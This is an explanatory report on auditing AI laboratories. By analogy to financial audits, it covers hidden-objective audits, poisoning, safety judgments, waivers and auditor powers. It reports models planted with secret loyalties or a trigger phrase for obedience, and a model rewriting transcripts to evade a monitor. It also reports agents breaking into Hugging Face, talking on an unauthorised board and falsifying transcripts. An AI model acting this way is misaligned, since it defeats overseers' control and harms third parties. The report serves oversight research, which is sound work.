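### Why size does not measure importance

Financial auditors can concentrate on large amounts because these distort profit most. If they ignore entries below a certain amount, a manager has to make many false ones to achieve much. Training has no such threshold, because the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. Renaming 10,000 files can leave the model unaffected, while deleting one minus sign in the reward code could teach it to do the opposite of what the laboratory wanted. Similarly, the instruction that altered Grok's search results in February was only one line long.

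The same is true of data. A few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model with billions of parameters, according to research summarised in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026).

An error's timing can matter more than its size. Redwood Research thinks the smaller error in Opus 4.6 could plausibly have affected the model's behaviour, especially because it came near the end of training. Modern training runs are also so large that a small percentage of one can be a lot of training. In its review of OpenAI's disclosure, Redwood thinks it plausible that a ten-thousandth or so of that training would exceed the amount in almost all published experiments on how quickly such training damages a model's chain of thought.

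An auditor should therefore rank changes by what they could affect. She should look closely at any edit to a reward that applies to every task, even an edit of one character, and at any change to the tests used to decide whether the laboratory may release the model. If resources allow, she can measure a change's effect by training with and without it, as in the tax example, though this shows only the effects she thinks to test for.

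### Looking for evidence in the model itself

A financial auditor who distrusts the inventory records can count the boxes in the warehouse. Similarly, an AI auditor can examine the finished model, which carries the effects of its training whether or not anyone recorded it. But nobody can read a model's aims from its weights, and asking the model may not reveal them.

Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could overcome this in a 2025 study, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Asking the model about its objective did not work. In a similar exercise by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, investigators had to identify models that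 were deliberately underperforming, and access to the models' answers alone was not enough.

These exercises tested only a few models, and a team can't repeat one after learning the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models and used an AI agent as the investigator. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, and planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy. The behaviours included a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and scepticism towards specific laws on AI. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

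The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus many varied openings that the model must continue as its own answer | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
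| Conversation, plus many passages of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The best tools all used a second AI model to produce a wide range of prompts. Tools for examining the model's internals helped in some cases but did worse overall. Training mattered more than the choice of tool. On models trained on example conversations and given the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

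One planted behaviour would be particularly hard for an auditor to detect. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this in ordinary conversation. When the investigator made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the models with the weaker training against confessing.

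A real audit could be harder than these figures suggest. All 56 models had a planted behaviour and the investigator was told to expect one, so the success rates don't show how often it would wrongly flag a model that had none. It was also allowed ten guesses, so even a successful investigation could produce nine false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that develop more diffusely. A more capable investigator might do better, though, because Haiku 4.5 often failed to use its tools well.

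Lamerton and Roger made the auditor's task harder by planting a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. They trained models of three sizes to encourage users with extreme views to take harmful action in favour of a particular politician, and to behave normally otherwise. The models did this in about 70% of suitable conversations, but almost never for a different politician.

Auditors found nothing by prompting a model until they knew which politician it favoured. Knowing what kind of user would trigger the behaviour did not help. With the politician's name, the best technique on any of the three models succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts (17%). When Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful examples into a larger amount of ordinary data, the success rate fell to 3% at most.

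Screening the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each dataset for how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the data was harmful, 5 of the 7 conversations with the highest rating came from the harmful set. When about 3% was harmful, 1 of the 3 did. These numbers are very small, but a single harmful example can be enough to start an investigation. If only 0.1% of the data were harmful, a sample of 100 would have less than a 10% chance of containing a harmful example, so the auditor would need to screen far more.

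Someone with authority over the screening could also practise evading it. In a test by Anthropic, a monitor reliably flagged about 90% of the cheating strategies the company tried. Mythos Preview then rewrote transcripts the monitor had reliably flagged. When the model could see the monitor's reasoning and try up to 50 times, about 40% of the strategies fell below the level Anthropic treats as severe. An outsider would rarely have that access, but a laboratory's leaders could arrange it. Lamerton and Roger add that newer poisoning methods may produce data that looks entirely harmless.

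Records and model tests are therefore most useful together. If the auditor finds 150 unexplained examples about one politician, she knows which name to use when testing the model. She can also use the record to choose an earlier model for comparison. With full knowledge of the planted behaviour, Lamerton and Roger's automated auditor elicited apparently loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the trained models. But it also elicited such behaviour in 70% of its conversations with the smallest model before any harmful training. Without that comparison, an auditor could easily have concluded that a model had been trained to be loyal when it had not. In a real audit, she could ask the same questions of the checkpoints from just before and just after the suspicious change.

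## Reviewing safety judgments and unusual training runs

A laboratory can keep a complete training record with no suspicious changes and still release a model it should have held back. Before a release, someone has to judge whether the model can do serious harm, how large the risk is, and whether the safeguards are good enough. These judgments resemble accounting estimates because nobody can measure the answer yet, and the people deciding often benefit from a particular answer.

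An auditor could apply the retrospective review to a laboratory's safety judgments, looking for past errors that let the laboratory release a model sooner or with fewer safeguards.

### Recording a judgment before release

The review works only if the laboratory writes down its judgment before it learns the outcome. The record should give the exact wording of the threshold, the evidence, the names of the people who decided, and any disagreement among them. It should also state what later finding would show that the judgment was mistaken.

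Without that last item, a judgment such as "the risk of catastrophe is very low" is almost impossible to check. Suppose a laboratory means a 0.1% chance per model. The chance of no catastrophe after ten releases is about 99% if that figure is right, and about 90% if the true figure is 1%. Ten uneventful releases would therefore be poor evidence for either figure.

Narrower assumptions are easier to check, as with accounting estimates whose outcomes reveal little. A laboratory could record, for example, that its filters cover all traffic from outside the company, or that its monitors would detect within a day any agent that left its test environment. Events could show either claim to be false within months.

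### OpenAI's judgments about Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has a Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

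On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for an unreleased model, Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 18 August, it still called the evidence preliminary in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

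OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) designated Astra Critical. The model had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 newer ones. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In work led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

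The August judgment holds up well. Later evidence supported it, and it delayed the release instead of hastening it.

OpenAI's judgment that Astra's safeguards were sufficient deserves a closer review because it allowed the release to go ahead. The company reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulated test meant to tempt models into attacking the surrounding systems, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did.

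OpenAI also disclosed contrary evidence. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published when it released Astra on 3 September, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra could control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to. Six days later, the company expanded the limitations in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. An auditor could count such corrections and note how many weakened the case for release, since one correction does not establish a pattern.

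The rating of GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to assess. OpenAI had rated the model High, one level below Critical. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was involved, that an unreleased model also played a key role, and that OpenAI did not know about the attack until a week later. Breaking into a real company looks much like Critical capability, but an auditor would need to know which model did what, and whether Hugging Face was a hardened target, before concluding that the High rating was wrong.

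Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. This is a partial defence of its decision to release GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of any judgment that the test environment was safe. Some employees had information relevant to that judgment early on. In a September letter to Anthropic, US Representative Casar noted that, by OpenAI's own account, an internal team had seen the models communicating without authorisation in late May, but nobody escalated the significance of this. Under the accounting rules for estimates, ignoring such information could count as an error.

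### Anthropic's judgments about weapons and misalignment

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

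An auditor could ask for a trial in which skilled scientists attempt harmless work comparable to developing a weapon, with and without the model. The trial would help show whether the model makes such work easier, without waiting for a real weapon.

The auditor would also have to know which definition of CB-2 Anthropic applied. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the people of concern, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic calls the change a clarification. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic granted that its models may give such people significant help, but found that the models did not meet the new definition. The finding may therefore have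 depended on the change in wording, which an auditor could test by asking Anthropic to make the judgment under both definitions.

Anthropic has already had to correct one judgment. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for February rated the risk as very low. The August report changed that rating to low because the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not been running on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges on those platforms without the filters.

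Anthropic had a model search the contractors' side of these exchanges. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, nearly all from the company's own teams or from deliberate tests of the models. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The low number is reassuring about harm, but the February rating was still wrong when Anthropic published it, since the company could have found the gap by checking its own systems. There is no evidence that anyone hid the gap.

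Anthropic's ratings of misalignment risk, the risk that a model itself acts against its developers' intentions, followed a similar course. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 much the same rating in February 2026, and in April rated Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". On 24 July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relied on a very low rating given to an earlier model.

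Six days later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. In August it raised the rating to low. It then found a fourth incident, which its first scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. Anthropic traced this one to an early version of Opus 4.6 and dated it to January, before the February rating.

Anthropic raised the risk rating because it was less certain, though it maintained that its arguments probably still supported "very low". A biased laboratory would have tried to keep the old rating. The blogger thezvi was less reassured, pointing out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had noticed these incidents only after OpenAI's troubles prompted a search. Anthropic's case depends partly on the claim that it would notice a model behaving badly.

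At both companies, trouble arose in places that the safety judgment had not properly covered, such as a contractor platform or a test environment. An auditor reviewing a new judgment should therefore first list everywhere the model runs, then check whether the judgment covers each place.

### When a laboratory changes its method

Auditors treat an unexplained change of method as a possible sign of bias. The clearest example in AI safety is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February and rewrote the company's framework for deciding what safeguards its models need.

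Under the old policy, a model that crossed a capability threshold required specified safeguards, and Anthropic implied that it would pause if it could not provide them. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new version dropped the implied pause. The new version also separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it adds regular Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals.

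Anthropic gave two main reasons for changing the policy. The first was that if it slowed down alone, less careful companies could take the lead. The second was that declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare it. The second reason is especially relevant to an auditor because Anthropic was acknowledging that its previous method rewarded biased estimates. The new version weakens that incentive by making less depend on whether a model has crossed a threshold.

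The timing also raises questions. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of policy changes that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder, and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it removed the threshold. The remaining threshold requires a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

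A manager about to fail a test might abandon it in the same way. But Anthropic had already published a report on Opus 4.6 written to the standard that crossing AI R&D-4 would have required, which counts against the suspicion that it dropped the test to avoid failing. The old test had also become hard to apply. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, models had become too capable for the available tests, so the company's conclusion about capability rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR (2026) published its original review, the update and a note of the differences, a record that a later auditor would want.

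Williams and Freund worry that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse. They also object that the company still largely assesses its own work. On balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise nobody expects Anthropic to keep, and they note that earlier versions already had an escape clause in case competitors did not adopt similar safeguards. But the clause counts against Anthropic's first reason, because it suggests the company had foreseen the problem of competition years before.

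thezvi expects laboratories to rewrite a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to respect the threshold's purpose when a model seems dangerous. In an earlier post, thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, judged that Anthropic had been right to release that model but that its process for such decisions was breaking down. If he is right, an auditor would learn more from reviewing each release decision than from checking whether the laboratory obeyed its thresholds.

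Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, was the fifth version in less than five months. Some changes were trivial, but an auditor comparing February's judgments with September's would have to apply the same version to both. Companies that change an accounting method often restate the previous year's figures for the same reason.

### Why the record supports only weak conclusions

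The table gives five of these judgments from 2026 and the direction of any miss.

| Judgment | Later evidence | Direction of any miss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February: risk is very low | Filters were off on contractor platforms, and Anthropic changed the rating to low | Towards release |
| Anthropic, July: misalignment risk is very low | Disclosure of three break-ins, and a rating of low in August | Towards release, if it was a miss |
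| OpenAI, 7 August: Astra may be Critical | OpenAI designated it Critical | None |
| Anthropic, 1 September: Mythos 5.1 is below CB-2 | No agreed way to check | Unknown |
| OpenAI, 1 September: Astra's safeguards are sufficient | OpenAI added caveats about its tests | Too early to tell |

At most two of these are misses, too few to show a pattern even if they were independent. Both came from the same company, which in each case did not know that its models were running in unintended conditions.

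Some mistakes are also easier to discover than others. If a laboratory releases a dangerous model, someone may report the harm, but needlessly holding back a safe one causes no incident that would reveal the error. Suppose an unbiased laboratory errs equally often in each direction, and that 60% of the errors favouring release are discovered but only 10% of the overcautious ones. Six out of seven known errors would then favour release. Five known errors in a row would all favour release about 46% of the time, compared with 3% for the bad-debt allowances discussed earlier.

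A laboratory that investigates itself will find more of its own mistakes than one that does not, so an auditor who ranked laboratories by known mistakes would penalize the most candid one. According to The Next Web, none of Anthropic's rivals has published anything comparable to its account of its failed safeguards.

A more basic problem is that nobody has agreed what counts as a wrong safety judgment. Accountants agree on whether a customer paid, but informed people can disagree about whether three break-ins during tests prove that a rating of "very low" was wrong. Anthropic's senior staff did disagree about whether to raise that rating. For now, an auditor can use the review to decide where to look harder in the next judgment, but not to establish that a laboratory is biased.

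### What makes a training run unusual

The procedure for significant unusual transactions could also have a counterpart in training. An auditor could treat a training run as unusual if it has any of these features:

- It is not part of the laboratory's plan for a release or a declared research project.
- Only a few people may know about it or use the resulting model.
- It is for a recipient whom the request does not name.
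- Someone has waived the normal review.

Legitimate runs will often meet this definition. Anthropic has an internal model, Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The company has no plans to release it and has not run the full set of pre-release tests on it. thezvi suggests several good reasons for keeping it internal, including that it may be specialised for the company's own work or too dangerous to release. A laboratory may also need secrecy to protect an unannounced product or to help a government find flaws in its networks. Some researchers, such as Lamerton and Roger, train models with hidden loyalties to test whether auditors can find them.

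Secrecy is therefore weak evidence on its own. The auditor should ask who the laboratory is keeping the secret from. A company can hide a product from competitors and still tell a director, a lawyer and its safety team. It is much harder to think of a good reason for hiding a run from everyone who could object to it.

Existing safety policies may not cover a small private run. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover internal models only when the company decides they could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. OpenAI requires Astra models to pass alignment tests before making them generally available to staff as coding agents, so a version meant for four people might never have to pass them. The auditor should take the list of runs from the computing records, not from the release plan.

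### A hypothetical private fine-tune

In this invented case, a laboratory's chief executive asks two engineers to fine-tune its newest model, which means training it a little further. They use 6,000 examples and finish in a weekend. The release plan does not mention the run, only four people can open the resulting weights, and the request names the recipient as "Partner 7". The chief executive has waived the safety tests because the run is small.

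She tells the auditor that a government agency wants help securing its networks and that the contract forbids her to name the agency. The auditor reads the examples. In 5,400 of them, the model finds flaws in software, which fits her account. The other 600 train it to obey anyone who begins a message with a certain phrase and never to reveal that the phrase exists.

The agency might have wanted this, perhaps so that its own staff could switch off the model's refusals. Or the chief executive might have wanted a model that secretly obeys her. The auditor can look for evidence that would be likely under only one of these explanations.

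| What the auditor checks | If the agency wanted it | If the chief executive wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The agency confirms the contract and the phrase | Nobody confirms the phrase, or she has a stake in the recipient |
| Specification | A document from before the run asks for the phrase | The phrase first appears in her message to the engineers |
| Location of the weights | Only the agency's machines and a sealed archive hold copies | A copy is running inside the laboratory |
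| Directors | A director with the right clearance knew about the phrase and the waiver | The directors knew only about a security contract |
| Later runs | No other model learned from this one | It wrote training data for the public model |

The contract would prove little, because it could be genuine, as many of Enron's were, while the chief executive used it as cover for the 600 examples. The auditor should find the agency's contact details independently, because a number supplied by the chief executive might belong to an accomplice.

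The last row matters because two runs can each look harmless on their own. A private model used only inside the company affects few people, and training a public model on another model's answers is ordinary. But if the public model learns from the private one, the hidden behaviour could reach millions of users. The auditor should therefore examine linked runs together, as with the sale and repurchase of the warehouse.

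The auditor can also ask whether the run would have made sense if everyone in the company had known about it. A tool for finding flaws would be just as useful to the agency if the laboratory's safety team had tested it, but a hidden phrase that gives one executive control would be much less useful to her once others knew about it.

If the agency refuses to answer, the auditor may be unable to decide between the explanations. The laboratory could still let someone with the right clearance compare the specification with the examples and report only whether they match. If the laboratory will not allow that, the auditor should report the purpose as unverified.

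The auditor also should not treat good security against outsiders as protection against management. A laboratory could fully meet a security standard that excludes sophisticated insiders and still have no defence against its own chief executive. In May 2025, Anthropic amended its ASL-3 Security Standard, which governs how it protects model weights, to exclude such insiders.

### Waivers of normal review

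Laboratories have to waive some safeguards. For example, to measure how dangerous a model could be, they often test a version that does not refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models in the company's three break-ins were deliberately running without cyber safeguards. The isolation around them failed because an outside company had misconfigured the test environment. Whoever approves a waiver should therefore check that the protections it relies on are working.

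A waiver can also apply to people it wasn't meant for. A setting meant only for internal use turned off Anthropic's biological filters for contractors. It also turned off logging, so finding the flagged exchanges later required going back to the raw transcripts. An auditor could have discovered the problem by comparing the accounts that used the setting with a list of employees.

Each waiver should state who approved it, why, which models and users it covers, and when it ends. No waiver should allow its own use to go unrecorded. The auditor can then check that the population of waivers is complete and look first at those that a senior leader requested and a subordinate approved.

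A laboratory could also test whether leaders use waivers to avoid bad results. Suppose it picks 20 waived runs at random, performs the skipped safety tests afterwards, and 6 of the models fail. If 1 in 20 models normally fails, the chance of 6 or more failures would be about 1 in 3,000. The auditor would then have good reason to ask who approved those six waivers and what they already knew about the models. There could still be an honest explanation, because researchers request waivers for unusual work, which may be riskier.

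## Who would do the testing and what power they would have

In the private fine-tune example, the auditor could read all 6,000 training examples because the invented laboratory let her. A real chief executive with something to hide might refuse, or replace her with someone who would investigate less. Financial auditors face the same problem, and American law protects them in several ways, many of which date from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. Auditors of AI laboratories have few of these protections so far.

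### How the law protects a financial auditor

Under section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the SEC's Rule 10A-3, a listed company's audit committee appoints the auditor, sets the fee and oversees the work. A chief financial officer who dislikes an auditor's questions therefore can't simply hire another firm. Committee members can't take consulting fees from the company. The committee must also give employees a confidential, anonymous way to raise concerns about the accounts, which might have helped the WorldCom staff who feared for their jobs.

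Section 303 and the SEC's Rule 13b2-2 forbid directors, officers and people acting under their direction to coerce, manipulate or mislead the auditor. A failed attempt can still break the rule if the person knew or should have known that success could make the accounts materially misleading.

Auditors must also report what they find. In AS 2401, the PCAOB directs them to report any evidence of fraud to an appropriate level of management, even a petty theft by a junior employee. They must tell the audit committee about any fraud that makes the accounts materially wrong, whoever committed it. They also evaluate whether missing controls against fraud are serious enough to report.

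If the directors do nothing, section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act may require the auditor to report to the SEC. The duty arises when the auditor concludes that an illegal act has materially affected the accounts, that managers and directors have not dealt with it properly, and that this failure will probably force the auditor to resign or withhold a clean opinion. The auditor must first report these conclusions to the full board, which then has one business day to inform the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If no copy arrives, the auditor must send its own report to the SEC within another business day, even if it resigns.

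When an auditor resigns, Item 304 of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires the company to disclose the change and any recent disagreements with the auditor. The departing auditor then writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. The PCAOB notes that the departing auditor may also have to disclose a possible fraud when the new auditor asks about it, or in response to a subpoena.

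The auditor's greatest power is probably to refuse a clean opinion. Listed companies have to file audited accounts, and the SEC generally does not accept accounts on which the auditor has declined to give an opinion. If managers withhold the ledger, the auditor can say that it lacks the evidence for an opinion, without having to prove that they are hiding a fraud. The company then has a serious problem with its investors and its regulator.

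Finally, the PCAOB inspects auditors and can discipline them, so an auditor who gives in to a client has something to fear as well.

### Why these powers often go unused

The audited company still pays for the audit. The company's audit committee sets the fee, but an auditor who accuses the managers may lose a client worth millions of dollars a year. Sarbanes-Oxley reduces this pressure by banning auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and by making the lead partner hand over to a colleague after five years. The ban would probably have stopped Andersen from helping to design Enron's Raptors and then auditing them. But the new partner works for the same firm, which can still lose the audit fee.

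Auditors also have no power to search a building or compel anyone to testify, so people who collude may still deceive them. Their duty to report an illegal act to the SEC applies only if they discover it.

When WorldCom staff denied its auditor, Andersen, access to the ledger, Andersen had the power to refuse to give an opinion but did not use it.

These protections also apply only to audits of a company's accounts. If an AI laboratory listed its shares, its financial auditor would have a strong right to see the ledger but no duty to examine the reward code.

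### What exists for AI laboratories

In 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, which requires large AI developers to have an outside audit every year. California passed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, about who may do such work. The European Commission enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Some American companies have also made voluntary promises.

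| Arrangement | Who chooses the examiner | Access to training records | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | The developer | Whatever is "reasonably necessary" to check compliance | A possible penalty from the state |
| California SB 813, criteria due by 2028 | The developer, if it wants an examiner at all | Whatever the developer agrees to | Nothing |
| California AB 1405, from 2029 | The developer, from a state register | Whatever another law or the contract provides | The auditor describes the gap in its report to the developer |
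| EU AI Act | The Commission | Whatever the Commission needs to assess compliance | A possible fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Presumably the company | Whatever the company agrees to | No legal penalty |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Presumably the company | Whatever the company agrees to | No legal penalty |

Only the European Commission can choose an examiner without the developer's agreement. No one listed in the table is required to assume that a laboratory's leaders may have overridden its controls.

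### Illinois

Of the three American states with AI safety laws (California, Illinois and New York), only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the requirement to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The first audits are due in 2028.

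Each developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on the framework. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. Of all the requirements in these laws, this one comes closest to addressing the risk of override.

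The framework has to cover ten topics, including how the developer protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". An auditor could use this requirement to ask who has changed a model and who approved the change. But a chief executive may have the authority to approve almost anything, and her change to the reward code would then be authorised. None of the ten topics specifically requires a complete record of training changes.

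Some of the rules on independence resemble those in accounting. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. However, the developer hires the auditor, and the audit rules don't require independent directors to make that decision, so a chief executive could appoint the auditor who will assess her own controls.

An auditor and a developer could easily disagree about which materials are "reasonably necessary". Suppose the developer promises in its framework that two people will approve every change to a model's weights. The auditor might ask for all the changes and approvals from the past year, while the developer offers only the written policy and three examples. The audit provisions don't name anyone to settle the dispute. The auditor can describe the refusal in the report, which must explain what information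 the auditor reviewed. The state's attorney general could treat the refusal as a violation.

The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Carahsoft, a distributor of software to governments. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a $1 million penalty is 0.005% of one year's revenue. A leader with a strong reason to hide a training run might be willing to pay it.

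The attorney general might not learn of the refusal promptly, because the audit provisions don't require the auditor to report it to the state. The auditor's report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send one to the authorities. The developer may remove trade secrets and security details, but it must explain the redactions as far as it can. Officials who ask for access to the report may still receive a redacted version.

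The Act also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their framework. This ban might cover a lie to an auditor, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. It is also less direct than the accounting rule against misleading or coercing the auditor.

### California

Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide what makes an organisation competent and independent enough to assess AI risks. It can then designate qualifying organisations as independent verification organisations. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary, and the bill's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) confirms that developers don't have to hire a verification organisation.

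A developer may still have a reason to hire an organisation, because if someone sues over harm caused by its AI system, the court can consider an audit done to a standard identified under the law, though it does not decide the case. But a developer that hires an organisation for this reason will probably prefer one that asks few difficult questions.

SB 813 partly guards against this by letting the state suspend or end an organisation's designation for conflicts of interest, poor records, or misrepresentations in its audit reports. The agency has not yet developed the procedures. They could eventually resemble the PCAOB's power to discipline auditors, but SB 813 does not itself require regular inspections of audit files.

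Under AB 1405, anyone who audits the AI controls that a company needs to comply with state law must be on a public register from 2029. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not evaluate their own work, and they must keep the documents that support their results for at least 10 years. People who had material responsibility for the subject of an audit in the past 12 months can't join the audit team.

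Auditors can't look for a job at the company while they are auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would also have stopped them from taking one for 12 months afterwards, but the legislature dropped this. An auditor who hopes to apply for a job at the company once the audit is over could therefore have a reason to be lenient with its leaders.

The report must describe any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. This is useful because readers could otherwise take an absence of findings as good news. But the auditor gives the report to the company it audited, so if the chief executive blocked access to a training run, few people other than her may read about it.

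### The European Commission

The European Commission can examine a general-purpose AI model without being hired by its developer. Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, it can demand the technical documentation that developers of these models must keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model, including its source code.

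Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so for breaking the underlying rules, refusing access to a model, or supplying misleading information. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, which is 600 times the largest first penalty in Illinois.

The Commission is closer to a regulator that can investigate than to an annual auditor. It can evaluate a model to investigate serious risks across the EU, or when the information it has received is insufficient, but it does not have to examine every laboratory's training changes each year. It would normally need a reason to investigate, and a leader concealing a change would try to avoid raising suspicion.

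### Voluntary promises

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026 (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, which are the main parts of the arrangement that protects financial auditors. But it is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

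Two weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. An evaluator who is in the building every week could notice things that an annual visitor would miss, such as a team that has stopped talking about its project. But an evaluator who depends on the company for a desk, a login and goodwill may find it harder to accuse its leaders, and the leaders could withdraw the invitation.

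### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed recent example of outsiders examining a laboratory's records. It concerns the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Although they were investigating the agents rather than the company's leaders, they faced many of the difficulties that an auditor looking for override would face.

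OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data, which OpenAI's staff selected. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board.

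METR then did something very like a completeness test. It picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its transcripts produced well over 95% of the board's activity. Parts of many transcripts were missing, so the records covered a bit over 90% of that activity.

This was a good test because the messages and the transcripts came from different records, so comparing them could reveal a gap in either. But it was more likely to find a large omission than a small one. If one typical agent out of 1,200 were missing, a random sample of 100 messages would have about an 8% chance of including one of its messages. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that it had. However, they found that agents had falsified small parts of at least 7% of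 the transcripts.

Several matters were outside the agreed scope:

- how training had produced the behaviour
- whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern
- how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked

The investigators also couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted. They were told it was a research model not meant for release, but OpenAI redacted some of the context about how it was trained and used. An auditor testing for override would have needed that information more than any other.

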